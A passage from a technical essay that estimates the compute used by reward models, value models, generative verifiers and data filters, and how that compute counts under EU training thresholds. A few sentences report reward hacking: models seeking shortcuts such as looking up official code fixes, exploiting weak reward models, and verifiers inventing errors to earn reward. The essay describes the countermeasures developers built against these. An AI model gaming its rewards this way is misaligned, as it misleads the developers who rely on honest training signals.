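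A downloaded encoder could also affect who counts as a model's provider in the EU. The Commission doesn't say whether its one-third test for companies that modify someone else's model includes the compute used earlier to train weights that the company adds. For SigLIP, this matters only if the original model took less than about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, which is below the criterion for general-purpose models. For the largest Perception Encoder, it could matter for original models trained with up to roughly 10^24 FLOP, even if the company itself trained only a small projector.

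## Reward models and value models

Training an ordinary reward model usually takes well under 1 percent of the compute used to pretrain the main model. But some recent reward models go through their own pretraining on trillions of tokens, and a value model can use as much compute during reinforcement learning as the main model does.

### Learning from comparisons

An ordinary reward model, also called a *scalar reward model*, is a language model with a different last layer. The new layer converts the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number, the score, instead of a probability for each possible next token.

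The training data consists of comparisons, each with a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer somebody preferred. The *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical method from 1952, converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training then adjusts the reward model to reduce the *pairwise loss*:

Loss = −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)

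Suppose the model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The formula predicts a 73 percent chance that a person prefers A. If the person did prefer A, the loss is 0.31. If the person preferred B, the loss is 1.31, and the update raises B's score relative to A's.

The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. Scores can therefore drift, which can cause problems when training data is noisy. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, added a penalty on large scores to prevent this. Without the penalty, their reward model became worse at picking the best answer as the number of candidates grew, and eventually did worse than random choice.

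When a reward model is trained on pairs of answers, nearly all the compute goes into passing both answers through the network, and almost none into the last layer and the loss. The usual formula of 6 × parameters × tokens therefore applies, with the tokens of both answers included.

### From scores to updates

Besides the reward model, most reinforcement learning setups include a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the main model from before reinforcement learning began. The developer subtracts a penalty from the reward that grows as the main model's token probabilities move away from the reference model's. The penalty limits this drift, which makes a frozen reward model's scores less reliable.

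A raw score is hard to learn from, because a score of 3 might be excellent for a difficult prompt and poor for an easy one. Training therefore subtracts a baseline from each score, and the difference is called the *advantage*.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) gets its baseline from a value model. At each token of an answer, the value model predicts the reward the finished answer will earn. If the prediction drops sharply after a wrong step in a calculation, PPO can penalise that step rather than the whole answer. The expected reward changes as the main model improves, so the developer has to keep training the value model on new rollouts.

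**GRPO**, or group relative policy optimisation, needs no value model. The main model writes several answers to the same prompt, and their average score serves as the baseline:

Advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If four answers score 1, 2, 2 and 3, their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, which is less precise than PPO's token-by-token estimates. If all the answers in a group score the same, their advantages are zero and the scores contribute nothing to the main model's training. The compute for writing and scoring those answers still counts.

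GRPO removes the value model but not the reward model. Direct preference optimisation, discussed earlier for Tülu, removes both by training directly on the comparisons. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) describes a method that computes the reward from the probabilities a language model assigns to the answer's tokens. This method doesn't require training a reward model, but computing the probabilities still takes a forward pass.

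### The compute in one PPO step

Suppose the main, reference, reward and value models each have N parameters, the main model generates T tokens of rollouts, and the developer uses each rollout for one update. For each model, a forward pass over the rollouts takes 2NT FLOP and training on them takes 6NT FLOP.

| Model | Work | FLOP | Treatment in the EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | Write the rollouts (2NT), train on them (6NT) | 8NT | Counted |
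| Reference model | Compute probabilities for the penalty | 2NT | Not named; probably counted |
| Reward model | Score the rollouts | 2NT | Running not named; probably counted |
| Value model | Predict reward (2NT), train on the result (6NT) | 8NT | Training exempt by name; prediction not named |
| Total | | 20NT | |

The main model accounts for 8 of the 20 units, or 40 percent. A developer who counts only the main model's updates would report 6 units, or 30 percent of the total.

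In this step, the European Commission's exemption for training auxiliary models clearly covers the 6NT of value-model training. It doesn't apply to the reward model, which is frozen and only runs inference. The reference model isn't on the list of exemptions, and its output helps determine each update, so its 2NT probably counts under the general rule.

The value model's first forward pass is harder to classify because its predictions both help train the value model and supply the baseline for updating the main model. Counting that pass gives a total of 14NT, while treating it as part of the exempt training gives 12NT. The 14NT total fits the general rule better, because the main model's update requires the baseline. If no exemption applies, the total under the five-step procedure is the full 20NT, since the value model keeps learning from the main model's rollouts.

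These proportions change with the number of training passes, and PPO often makes several over the same rollouts. With k passes, the main and value models each take (2 + 6k)NT, while the reference and reward models still take 2NT each. At four passes the total is 56NT, and the reward model's share falls from 10 percent to less than 4 percent.

GRPO has no value model, which removes 8NT and leaves a total of 12NT. The EU guidelines don't exempt any of that 12NT by name. GRPO uses less compute per token than PPO, but not necessarily less per prompt. Eight answers to one prompt under GRPO take 4.8 times as much compute as one answer of the same length under PPO.

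The models also often differ in size. A reward model with a quarter of the main model's parameters takes 0.5NT instead of 2NT. If the main model predicts reward through an extra output layer, most of the value model's compute is avoided.

### Small reward models and larger datasets

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) set the pattern of supervised fine-tuning, then training a reward model on human preferences, then PPO. Training the first generations of reward models was short because human comparisons were expensive to collect. In the earlier example, even a reward model as large as Llama 3.1 405B took less than 0.2 percent of pretraining compute to train, after allowing for repeated rounds and averaged weights.

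Two open reward models show the usual scale of training a few years ago. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu et al., 2025) reports that the first Skywork reward models were trained on 80,000 comparisons and the InternLM2 ones on 2.4 million. If a comparison averages 2,000 tokens, training took about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP for the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model and about 5.8 × 10^20 FLOP for the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model.

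Developers have since found ways to get far more comparisons. For *WorldPM* (2025), Wang, Lin and colleagues took about 15 million from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users vote on replies. They counted the reply with more net votes as the preferred one. They then trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on these comparisons.

Inputs could be at most 2,048 tokens long, so a comparison had at most 4,096 tokens. The largest model's training therefore took no more than:

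6 × 72 billion × 15 million × 4,096 ≈ 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP

Many forum posts are much shorter than the limit. If an answer and its question averaged 500 tokens, the figure would be about 0.65 × 10^22 FLOP. Both estimates are far smaller than the inherited compute, which is about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP if Qwen2.5 trained on 18 trillion tokens.

The effect of the extra data depended on the test. The reward models became steadily better at spotting answers with deliberate flaws. On questions with a correct answer, the 72-billion-parameter model kept improving while the smallest one did not. On tests of people's subjective preferences, more data brought no clear improvement at any size. Wang and colleagues suggest that style is part of the reason, because their models came to give less weight to length and formatting while some annotators still favoured longer answers.

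The forum training was most useful when the developers had few comparisons of their own. After further training on about 7,000 human comparisons, the largest model identified the correct answer to coding problems 78.8 percent of the time, compared with 70.5 percent for a version without the forum data. With 800,000 comparisons, the two versions scored 82.4 and 82.3 percent. A developer with plenty of good comparisons may therefore gain little from spending additional compute on forum training.

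*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) makes a stronger case for data quality over quantity. Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected 40 million comparisons, kept 26 million after checks by people and language models, and trained eight reward models with up to 8 billion parameters. Assuming 2,000 tokens per comparison, training the largest for one pass over the data took about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The limit of roughly 16,000 tokens per input caps that figure at about 4 × 10^22 FLOP.

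The best model trained only on the 26 million comparisons averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. The number of comparisons alone didn't explain the improvement. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons didn't improve on the starting model. A preliminary version of the final model outscored the 70-billion-parameter model after training on only about 290,000 checked comparisons.

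Checking the data may have taken more compute than training on it. In the large automatic stage, the developers used two earlier reward models to decide which comparisons to keep. If each had 8 billion parameters and scored 39 million comparisons, their forward passes together took about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, as much as the final training. Language models also relabelled some of the comparisons, which would add to the total. An estimate based only on the finished reward model and its 26 million comparisons would leave out the compute for both filtering and relabelling.

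### Reward models with their own pretraining

The largest estimate here is for POLAR, a reward model from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University. Dou and colleagues wanted a training task that, like predicting the next token, needs no human labels. They had many language models continue pieces of text and trained the reward model to recognise when two continuations came from the same model.

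Each pretraining example has a reference answer and two candidates, one written by the same model as the reference and the other by a different model. The pairwise loss trains POLAR to give the first candidate a higher score. The developers then fine-tuned POLAR on 150,000 examples in which people had ranked three answers. In reinforcement learning, POLAR scores the main model's rollout by comparing it with a good reference answer to the same prompt.

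The 7-billion-parameter version trained on 3.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 7 billion × 3.6 trillion ≈ 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP

This estimate may be too low because POLAR reads the reference twice, once with each candidate. For every three answers of equal length, it processes four answers' worth of tokens. If the 3.6 trillion tokens count each answer once, the model processed about 4.8 trillion, and the estimate rises to 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP.

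The chip time is consistent with either estimate. Pretraining ran for 175 hours on 912 Nvidia H800s, which have the same 16-bit peak speed as the H100. The lower estimate implies 27 percent utilisation and the higher estimate implies 36 percent, so the higher one fits the typical range of 30 to 50 percent somewhat better.

This figure covers only POLAR's own training. POLAR started from an InternLM2.5 language model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, for an inherited compute of about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The developers generated POLAR's training data with 184 language models and checkpoints, most with fewer than 10 billion parameters but some with about 70 billion. If they used the base models and checkpoints equally, the average size was about 12 billion parameters, and generating the text took roughly 0.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

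Under the EU guidelines, a provider can leave out the compute for both pretraining and fine-tuning POLAR, because the exemption for training reward models has no size limit. The exemption probably also covers the compute used to generate the text, because that text was used to train the reward model and not the main model.

Dou and colleagues tested the value of the pretraining by using different reward models to train InternLM3, an 8-billion-parameter model, with PPO. The table gives InternLM3's average score on 20 benchmarks.

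| Reward model used in PPO | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Ordinary reward model, same human data | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| With reference answers, no POLAR pretraining | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Full POLAR | 62.6 | 63.2 |

Pretraining added about 3 points with the smaller reward model and 2.4 with the larger. The small pretrained model outperformed the large one without pretraining. Some of POLAR's advantage over other reward models came from the reference answers, which the developers took from strong models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. But the comparison in the table separates that effect from the effect of pretraining.

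The large POLAR took about 15 times as much compute as the small one. Using it instead of the small one raised the average benchmark scores of four main models by 0.6 to 3.6 points. In smaller experiments, Dou and colleagues found that POLAR's loss on held-out data fell predictably as compute increased. Their fitted curve implies that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 8 percent, so a developer who wants a better reward model has a reason to keep scaling, although the returns diminish.

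Fine-tuning the larger POLAR model on human data took 8 GPU hours, compared with about 160,000 for its pretraining. But fine-tuning raised the smaller model's accuracy in predicting human preferences from 66 to 74 percent.

### Successors in 2026

Some newer work avoids human labels without such a large increase in compute. Fan and colleagues split mathematical web pages into openings and continuations, then trained reward models to score the real continuation of each opening above continuations from elsewhere in the batch. They used only 11 million tokens, so the simple formula gives 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP for their largest model, which has 7 billion parameters.

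However, the method pairs every opening in a batch with every continuation, so a batch of 32 requires 1,024 scores rather than 32. If the 11 million tokens refer to the original text, the compute could be about 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP. Anyone estimating the compute for this kind of training needs to know how many sequences the model processed, because the dataset size alone can be misleading.

The training raised the average score on *RewardBench 2* by up to 7.7 points over an untrained scoring layer. In mathematics, the resulting models were at least as useful as strong supervised reward models of similar size. They were much weaker as general reward models. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 57.0 on the benchmark, compared with 84.1 for the best Skywork-Reward-V2 model trained only on the 26 million checked comparisons.

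*WildReward* (2026) describes reward models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained on user feedback from real conversations. They outperformed some 70-billion-parameter reward models, another sign that the source of the data can matter more than model size.

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) reduced training compute further by freezing a model that reads images and text and training only a small scoring layer, with a few thousand parameters, on the frozen model's internal state. This took about a thousandth of the compute of fine-tuning, and the 32-billion-parameter version matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on three benchmarks. But scoring an answer still requires running the large frozen model, so the method saves much less compute in use than in training.

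Benchmark scores may be a poor guide to what the compute achieved. Li and colleagues retrained the scoring layer on answers from the model they wanted to improve. The retrained version reduced hallucinations in image captions, although it scored lower on every reward benchmark. POLAR's two sizes predicted preferences about equally well, but the larger one was better for reinforcement learning.

The estimates below cover each reward model's own training compute and exclude the compute used to write or check its data.

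| Reward model | Training data | Own training FLOP | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Skywork series, 27 billion parameters | 80,000 comparisons, 2,000 tokens each assumed | 2.6 × 10^19 | 0.0003% |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 2.4 million comparisons, 2,000 tokens each assumed | 5.8 × 10^20 | 0.006% |
| WorldPM, 72 billion | 15 million comparisons, at most 4,096 tokens each | At most 2.7 × 10^22 | At most 0.27% |
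| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | 26 million comparisons, 2,000 tokens each assumed | 2.5 × 10^21 | 0.03% |
| POLAR, 1.8 billion | 0.94 trillion tokens | 1.0–1.4 × 10^22 | 0.10–0.14% |
| POLAR, 7 billion | 3.6 trillion tokens | 1.5–2.0 × 10^23 | 1.5–2.0% |
| Fan and colleagues, 7 billion | 11 million tokens, batches of 32 assumed | 1.5 × 10^19 | 0.0002% |

### When the compute is negligible

A developer can usually confirm with one calculation that training a reward model only on comparisons takes negligible compute. If the reward model is as large as the main model, its training reaches 1 percent of pretraining compute only when it processes 1 percent as many tokens. For a main model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, that means 150 billion tokens, or 75 million comparisons of 2,000 tokens each, which is almost three times the size of the checked Skywork dataset. A smaller reward model would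 need more comparisons to reach 1 percent.

Generating millions of answers to build a reward model takes little compute compared with pretraining a frontier model. Ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each from a 405-billion-parameter model take about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.02 percent of the pretraining compute of Llama 3.1 405B. The joint essay by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind nonetheless calls building reward models computationally intensive, partly because a laboratory might generate millions of answers for them.

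Pretraining a reward model on trillions of tokens can take a substantial fraction of the compute used to pretrain a main model. The larger POLAR took between 21 and 28 percent as much compute as pretraining an 8-billion-parameter main model on 15 trillion tokens. It also took about 100 times as many GPU hours as one PPO run that used it to train a main model of about that size, though the same reward model can be used in many runs. POLAR's compute, about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, is small compared with a frontier model's, but a 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data would take at least 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 15 percent of the EU threshold.

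The compute that running a reward model adds depends on its size relative to the main model. In the PPO step above, a reward model of equal size adds a quarter to the main model's compute, while a 7-billion-parameter model scoring a 405-billion-parameter one adds about 0.4 percent. Total reward-model compute also grows with the amount of reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that the most efficient share of training to spend on reinforcement learning rises as the overall budget grows.

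A value model is harder to ignore because it often has to be large and trains throughout reinforcement learning. Suppose pretraining took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the main model's part of PPO took 0.6 × 10^24. With equal-sized models and one pass over the data, the reference and reward models add 0.15 × 10^24 each, for a total of 9.9 × 10^24. The value model's forward pass adds another 0.15 × 10^24, which brings the total to 10.05 × 10^24 and puts the main model over the EU threshold, even with all of the value model's exempt training left out.

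## Generative verifiers in reasoning training

A generative verifier usually takes little compute to train, but running it can take more compute than the main model uses in the same stage of reinforcement learning. The compute needed to run it depends mainly on how much text it reads and writes, and on how many judgements it makes per rollout. Some developers now have the main model judge its own answers, which makes it harder to separate the verifier's compute from the main model's.

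### Judging by writing

Unlike an ordinary reward model, a generative verifier writes its judgement token by token, and a simple program then extracts the verdict or score from the text. Any capable language model can do this with a suitable prompt. *Generative Reward Models* (2024), for example, uses a prompt to instruct a model to act as an impartial judge, compare two answers and briefly explain the comparison, without being influenced by the answers' order or length.

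A generative verifier uses extra compute to write its judgement. It can write a different judgement each time, so a developer can use more compute to sample several and add up their scores, which gives a more accurate result. An ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score every time, so running it again doesn't help. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested repeated sampling in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* with DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter verifier. Its average score on tests for reward models was 67.9 with one sampled judgement, 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32.

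### Where a program can check the answer

A developer doesn't need a verifier when an ordinary program can check the result. Programs can check numerical answers and run unit tests on code, and a proof checker such as Lean can confirm every step of a proof written in its formal language. Programs can also check some less obvious tasks. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, Nvidia built a simulated office in which the model sends emails and schedules meetings, and a program compares the resulting databases with the correct ones. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, a program scores how accurately a model tracks an object through a video.

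These checks add almost nothing to training compute. DeepSeek can run hundreds of thousands of isolated test environments at once, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). If 300,000 of them each kept one processor core busy for a month at 10 billion operations per second, they would perform about 8 × 10^21 operations, less than 0.1 percent of 10^25. Most would be integer operations, which count in California but not in the EU.

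Programs can only check what a developer specifies. When Nano was trained to summarise documents in a required format, Nvidia rewarded the format without scoring the content. Models can also find shortcuts. When Nvidia trained a coding model for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, it deleted later versions of the code from each test environment and blocked downloads so that the model could not look up the official fix.

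*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) points out that checking only the final answer also rewards a model that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning. Proofs in ordinary language, research reports and conversations often have no final answer to check.

Even short answers can need a verifier, since people write the same result in many ways. Nvidia trained one of Nemotron 3.5 Super's teacher models on science, mathematics and coding problems. It ran tests on the code and used another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to judge the science and mathematics answers.

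### Training a verifier

Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-GRM from Google's Gemma 2 model in two stages. First, they fine-tuned it on 1.07 million general examples and 186,000 written judgements, most of which an older DeepSeek model had produced. They kept only judgements that agreed with the known preference and dropped cases that the older model always got right.

The second stage was reinforcement learning on 237,000 examples. For each one, the verifier wrote four judgements. A judgement received a reward of 1 if it scored the best answer highest or, when there was only one answer, gave it the correct score. Otherwise the reward was −1. The verifier learned to write its own principles for each case, such as accuracy or clarity, and then criticise each answer against them. Without the principles, its average benchmark score fell from 69.9 to 67.5.

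The two stages took 19.2 and 15.6 hours on 128 Nvidia A100 processors, or about 4,450 GPU hours. At 30 to 50 percent utilisation, they used 1.5 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, at most 0.025 percent of the EU threshold. The compute inherited from Gemma 2 is about a thousand times as large, at 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP if that model was trained on 13 trillion tokens.

When the verifier gave a single judgement, writing it out raised the average score modestly. DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9, compared with 68.6 for an ordinary reward model that Liu and colleagues trained from the same base with comparable data. On questions with a checkable answer, the ordinary model was clearly better, at 66.7 against 59.8.

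Nvidia trained its verifier for Nano to match human ratings more closely. For each pair of answers, the verifier predicts a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 for each one and a ranking from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). Its reward is the negative sum of its errors:

Reward = −10 × (1 if the format is wrong, otherwise 0) − error in score 1 − error in score 2 − error in ranking

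If people gave two answers scores of 4 and 2 and a ranking of 2, and the verifier predicts scores of 5 and 2 and a ranking of 1, its reward is −2. Nvidia gives the batch sizes for this training but no GPU hours.

### Checking the verifier

The model DeepSeekMath-V2 writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language, and its training depended on a verifier that could find errors without a reference solution. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs as 1 if complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors and 0 if fatally flawed. They then trained the verifier by reinforcement learning to list a proof's problems and predict its score.

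A verifier could earn this reward by correctly giving a bad proof a score of 0 while inventing the errors it listed. The developers therefore trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to check whether the listed errors existed and justified the score, and they multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its predicted scores were as accurate as before.

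As the proof-writing model improved, its remaining mistakes became harder to find. Shao and colleagues responded by spending more compute on each label:

1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, the meta-verifier writes several assessments, and a majority has to confirm the problem.
3. If enough confirmed analyses give the proof its lowest score, that score becomes the label. If no reported problem holds up, the label is 1.
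4. The developers discard unclear cases or send them to mathematicians.

In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely. The new labels then trained a better verifier, which trained a better proof-writing model.

Labelling takes more effort when each analysis is less likely to catch an error. If each analysis has a 50 percent chance, five independent analyses are enough for a 95 percent chance that at least one catches the error. If the chance per analysis falls to 10 percent, 29 are needed.

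DeepSeek gives neither GPU hours for this training nor the number of analyses per proof, so any estimate is hypothetical. The base model has 37 billion active parameters. Suppose each proof gets 29 analyses, three of them report a problem, and each of those three gets eight assessments, for a total of 53 texts per proof. If the model reads and writes 10,000 tokens for each text, labelling 100,000 proofs takes about 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.04 percent of the EU threshold. This is small for a frontier model, but more than the compute used for all of DeepSeek-GRM's training.

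The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad using a search that started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof. These 4,096 analyses per problem took place after training, so they count toward training compute only if a developer trains another model on the resulting proofs.

### Rubrics and self-judging

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a good answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends basing rubrics on expert knowledge and weighting the criteria so that factual accuracy counts for more than style. A rubric can also include common mistakes that lower the score. Each criterion should make sense on its own, so that a person or a model can judge it without specialist knowledge.

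This makes reinforcement learning possible for tasks like research reports, but it can multiply the number of judgements. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a judge model with about 3 billion active parameters scores a report from 0 to 4 on one criterion at a time, so a rubric with 20 criteria requires 20 calls per report.

Moonshot AI had its 2025 model Kimi K2 judge its own answers on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. The developers first fine-tuned the model on preference data to give it some skill at judging. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote several answers to a prompt and compared them in pairs against rubrics. Some rubrics set out general values, some were meant to block known ways of gaming the reward, and human annotators wrote others for particular tasks.

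Moonshot also kept training the critic on rollouts from tasks whose results programs could check, so that its judgement would improve as its answers improved. Moonshot has not published a separate compute figure for the judging.

Writing the rubrics can take compute too. The joint essay by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind notes that Moonshot used models to generate whole training environments for Kimi K2, including tasks and rubrics, and that counting rules don't neatly capture this work. But a developer can write a rubric once and use it for every answer to the same prompt, so writing rubrics usually takes less compute than judging answers.

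### The cost of running a verifier

The usual formula for forward passes applies to the tokens a verifier reads as well as those it writes:

FLOP per judgement ≈ 2 × verifier parameters × (tokens read + tokens written)

If the verifier and the main model each have N parameters, and the verifier reads a rollout of T tokens and writes T tokens about it, one judgement takes 2N × 2T = 4NT FLOP. The main model uses 8NT FLOP on the same rollout, as in the PPO step in the previous section. Two judgements therefore take as much compute as the main model. Four take twice as much, which brings the total to three times what the main model uses alone.

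Real setups differ widely from this example, as the table shows. The lengths in the Nemotron rows are assumptions.

| Setup | Assumptions | Verifier compute as a multiple of the main model's |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, same size as the main model | Reads the rollout once | 0.25 |
| Verifier of the same size, one judgement | Reads and writes T tokens | 0.5 |
| Verifier of the same size, four judgements | Reads and writes T tokens each time | 2 |
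| Verifier of the same size, 32 judgements | Reads and writes T tokens each time | 16 |
| Nemotron 3.5 reasoning teacher, short answers | Rollout of 40,000 tokens; judge reads 1,000 and writes 500 | 0.01 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, each answer compared with the next | Rollout of 5,000 tokens; judge reads 2,500 and writes 5,000 | 2.75 |
| The same, with every pair compared | As above, 7.5 comparisons per rollout | 21 |

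The judge in the reasoning teacher's training needs only 1 percent as much compute as the main model because it can skip the long reasoning before the answer, which a proof verifier can't do.

Nano's verifier also judged only final answers, but it had 22 billion active parameters, while Nano had about 3 billion. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* describes training the same kind of verifier and comparing every pair of answers to a prompt to get a better signal.

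Even so, the verifier could take little compute compared with pretraining. Under the table's assumptions, judging a thousand of Nano's batches would take about 7 × 10^20 FLOP. That is 0.15 percent of Nano's pretraining compute if pretraining used 25 trillion tokens. Comparing every pair would raise the share to about 1.1 percent.

**Larger verifiers.** Nvidia found that larger main models were more likely to exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially a smaller one. It therefore built a verifier for Nemotron 3 Ultra that is as large as Ultra, so it is realistic to assume that both models have N parameters. The verifier can also judge answers against a list of principles. It writes a score for each principle before its overall judgement, so it generates more text when the list is longer.

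For Nemotron 3.5, Nvidia trained a new version of this verifier with a penalty on long reasoning to make it generate fewer tokens. It also used *multi-token prediction*, in which a small added component predicts several tokens ahead and the full model checks them together. This saves time but not operations, because the full model also processes the predictions it rejects. When Nemotron 3.5 Super predicted seven tokens at a time, it accepted about 4.6 on average. A verifier with the same acceptance rate would process about eight tokens for every 4.6 it kept, so the simple formula would count little more than half of the compute used for generation.

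The formula can also overestimate compute. If a judge scores a 5,000-token report on 20 criteria of 200 tokens each, in a separate call for each criterion, the calls contain 104,000 tokens. If every call begins with the report, the developer can process it once and reuse the stored results. The judge then processes only about 9,000 tokens, so counting every token in every call would give a figure more than ten times too high.

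Hardware records may not show how much compute the judge models used. For *Nemotron 3 Super*, Nvidia ran training, text generation and the judge models on one cluster, which grew to about 1,000 GPUs. It gives no separate figure for the judges.

Liu and colleagues warn that verifiers are much less efficient than ordinary reward models of the same size, which hinders their large-scale use in reinforcement learning. Running several judgements in parallel limits the delay but doesn't reduce the number of operations.

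Filtering judgements can work better than generating more of them. Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model to select the most reliable judgements, which raised the average score with eight judgements to 72.0, higher than with 32 unfiltered ones. If this extra model is as large as the verifier and processes both the answer and the judgement, it doubles the compute per judgement. Generating and filtering eight judgements would then take half as much compute as generating 32 without filtering.

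Longer reasoning by the verifier can even produce a worse main model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports experiments that used 4-billion-parameter verifiers to train main models of the same size. With a trained verifier that gave only its verdict, the main model's quality rating peaked at 961. With one that reasoned first, the rating peaked at 803 and later fell to 501, below the 542 reached at the same point with an untrained reasoning verifier. The verifier that was most accurate on a fixed test was also not necessarily the best one to train with. These models are small, so the result may not hold for frontier training, but a developer shouldn't assume that spending more compute on a verifier makes the main model more capable.

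### When the verifier and the main model share weights

Compute is easiest to count when the verifier is a separate model that stays frozen, because each model's compute can be calculated from its own parameters and tokens. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes a verifier based on an 8-billion-parameter model. The developers trained it on a fixed set of preferences and froze it before reinforcement learning began on a much larger main model.

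Nvidia trained the verifier for Nemotron 3 Ultra from Ultra's own fine-tuned checkpoint, as their matching sizes suggested. Ultra's total already includes the compute used to produce that checkpoint. The verifier's later training is counted separately because the resulting weights weren't put back into Ultra.

In each round of training DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues trained the verifier first and then started the proof-writing model from the verifier's weights. Training the verifier was therefore an earlier stage in training the released model, and its compute counts, as it would for any other starting checkpoint. The compute for labelling proofs also counts under the European rule on non-public synthetic data, because the labels were used to train weights that the released model inherited.

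The boundary between generator and verifier is least clear when a developer trains one network to answer and judge at once, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2. DeepSeek did the same for DeepSeek-V4 and dropped ordinary reward models. On tasks that are hard to check, the model judges rollouts against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge and answer together. DeepSeek reports that this makes the scores robust and requires few human annotations.

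A developer can still use logs to separate some of the compute. If every training example is either an answer or a judgement, the developer can count the tokens of each kind and apply the usual formulas. This gives the number of operations used for judging, but not how much they improved the answers, because both kinds of training change the same weights.

Sometimes the operations can't be clearly divided between generation and verification. The proof-writing model in DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to write a proof and an analysis of that proof in a single output. The reward gave the proof a weight of 0.76 and the analysis 0.24. But the developers used GRPO, which gives every token in an output the same advantage, so a good analysis also reinforces the proof that came before it. Dividing the compute 76 to 24 would be wrong because those numbers are reward weights, not counts of operations.

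The safest method is to count all joint training, because it changes the released model's weights, and to count the forward passes used for judging as running compute. If the logs allow it, the developer should also report separately the compute used to train the model to judge. A provider in the EU may need that figure, because the exemption for auxiliary models arguably applies even when the main model serves as its own auxiliary model.

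The choice could decide whether a model exceeds the EU threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3 percent below the threshold. Suppose a developer gives a model of this size 300 billion tokens of rollouts, has it write one judgement of equal length for each, and trains it on the judgements as well. Training on the judgements requires processing the rollouts too, so it takes 6N × 2T, or 12NT FLOP, where N is the number of active parameters and T is the number of rollout tokens.

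| Work | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.70 × 10^24 | 9.70 × 10^24 |
| Writing rollouts and training on them (8NT) | 0.12 × 10^24 | 9.82 × 10^24 |
| Writing judgements (4NT) | 0.06 × 10^24 | 9.88 × 10^24 |
| Training on judgements (12NT) | 0.18 × 10^24 | 10.05 × 10^24 |

Under the general rule, the model exceeds the threshold unless the exemption covers learning to judge. Whether it does is a question of interpretation that better measurement can't settle.

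DeepSeek did the joint training in specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then distilled more than ten of them into the final model. Under the EU's distillation exemption, a provider could probably leave out the specialists' training, including their training as judges, but not their forward passes on the final model's outputs. If the final model started from one specialist's weights, that specialist's training would also count.

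## Classifiers that filter training data and classifiers that screen use

A classifier generates little or no text, so the compute needed to run it depends almost entirely on how much text it processes. A data filter processes trillions of tokens before pretraining starts, which usually takes far more compute than training the filter did. A safety classifier processes users' messages and the main model's responses, so most of its compute is used after release and doesn't count toward the main model's total. Some classifiers are used both to filter training data and to screen use.

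### How developers build a data filter

A large language model is good at judging whether a web page is worth training on, but having one judge every page is too expensive. *LittleLearner* (2026), which describes building a training dataset limited to primary-school knowledge, estimates that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu with Google's Gemini Flash would cost about $46 million. FineWeb-Edu is a public dataset of 1.3 trillion tokens of educational web text, which is small compared with a frontier model's training data.

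To filter training data with a classifier, developers usually have a large model label a sample of pages, train a small classifier to predict the labels, and then score the whole corpus with it. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how FineWeb-Edu was made this way, in enough detail to estimate the compute used in each step.

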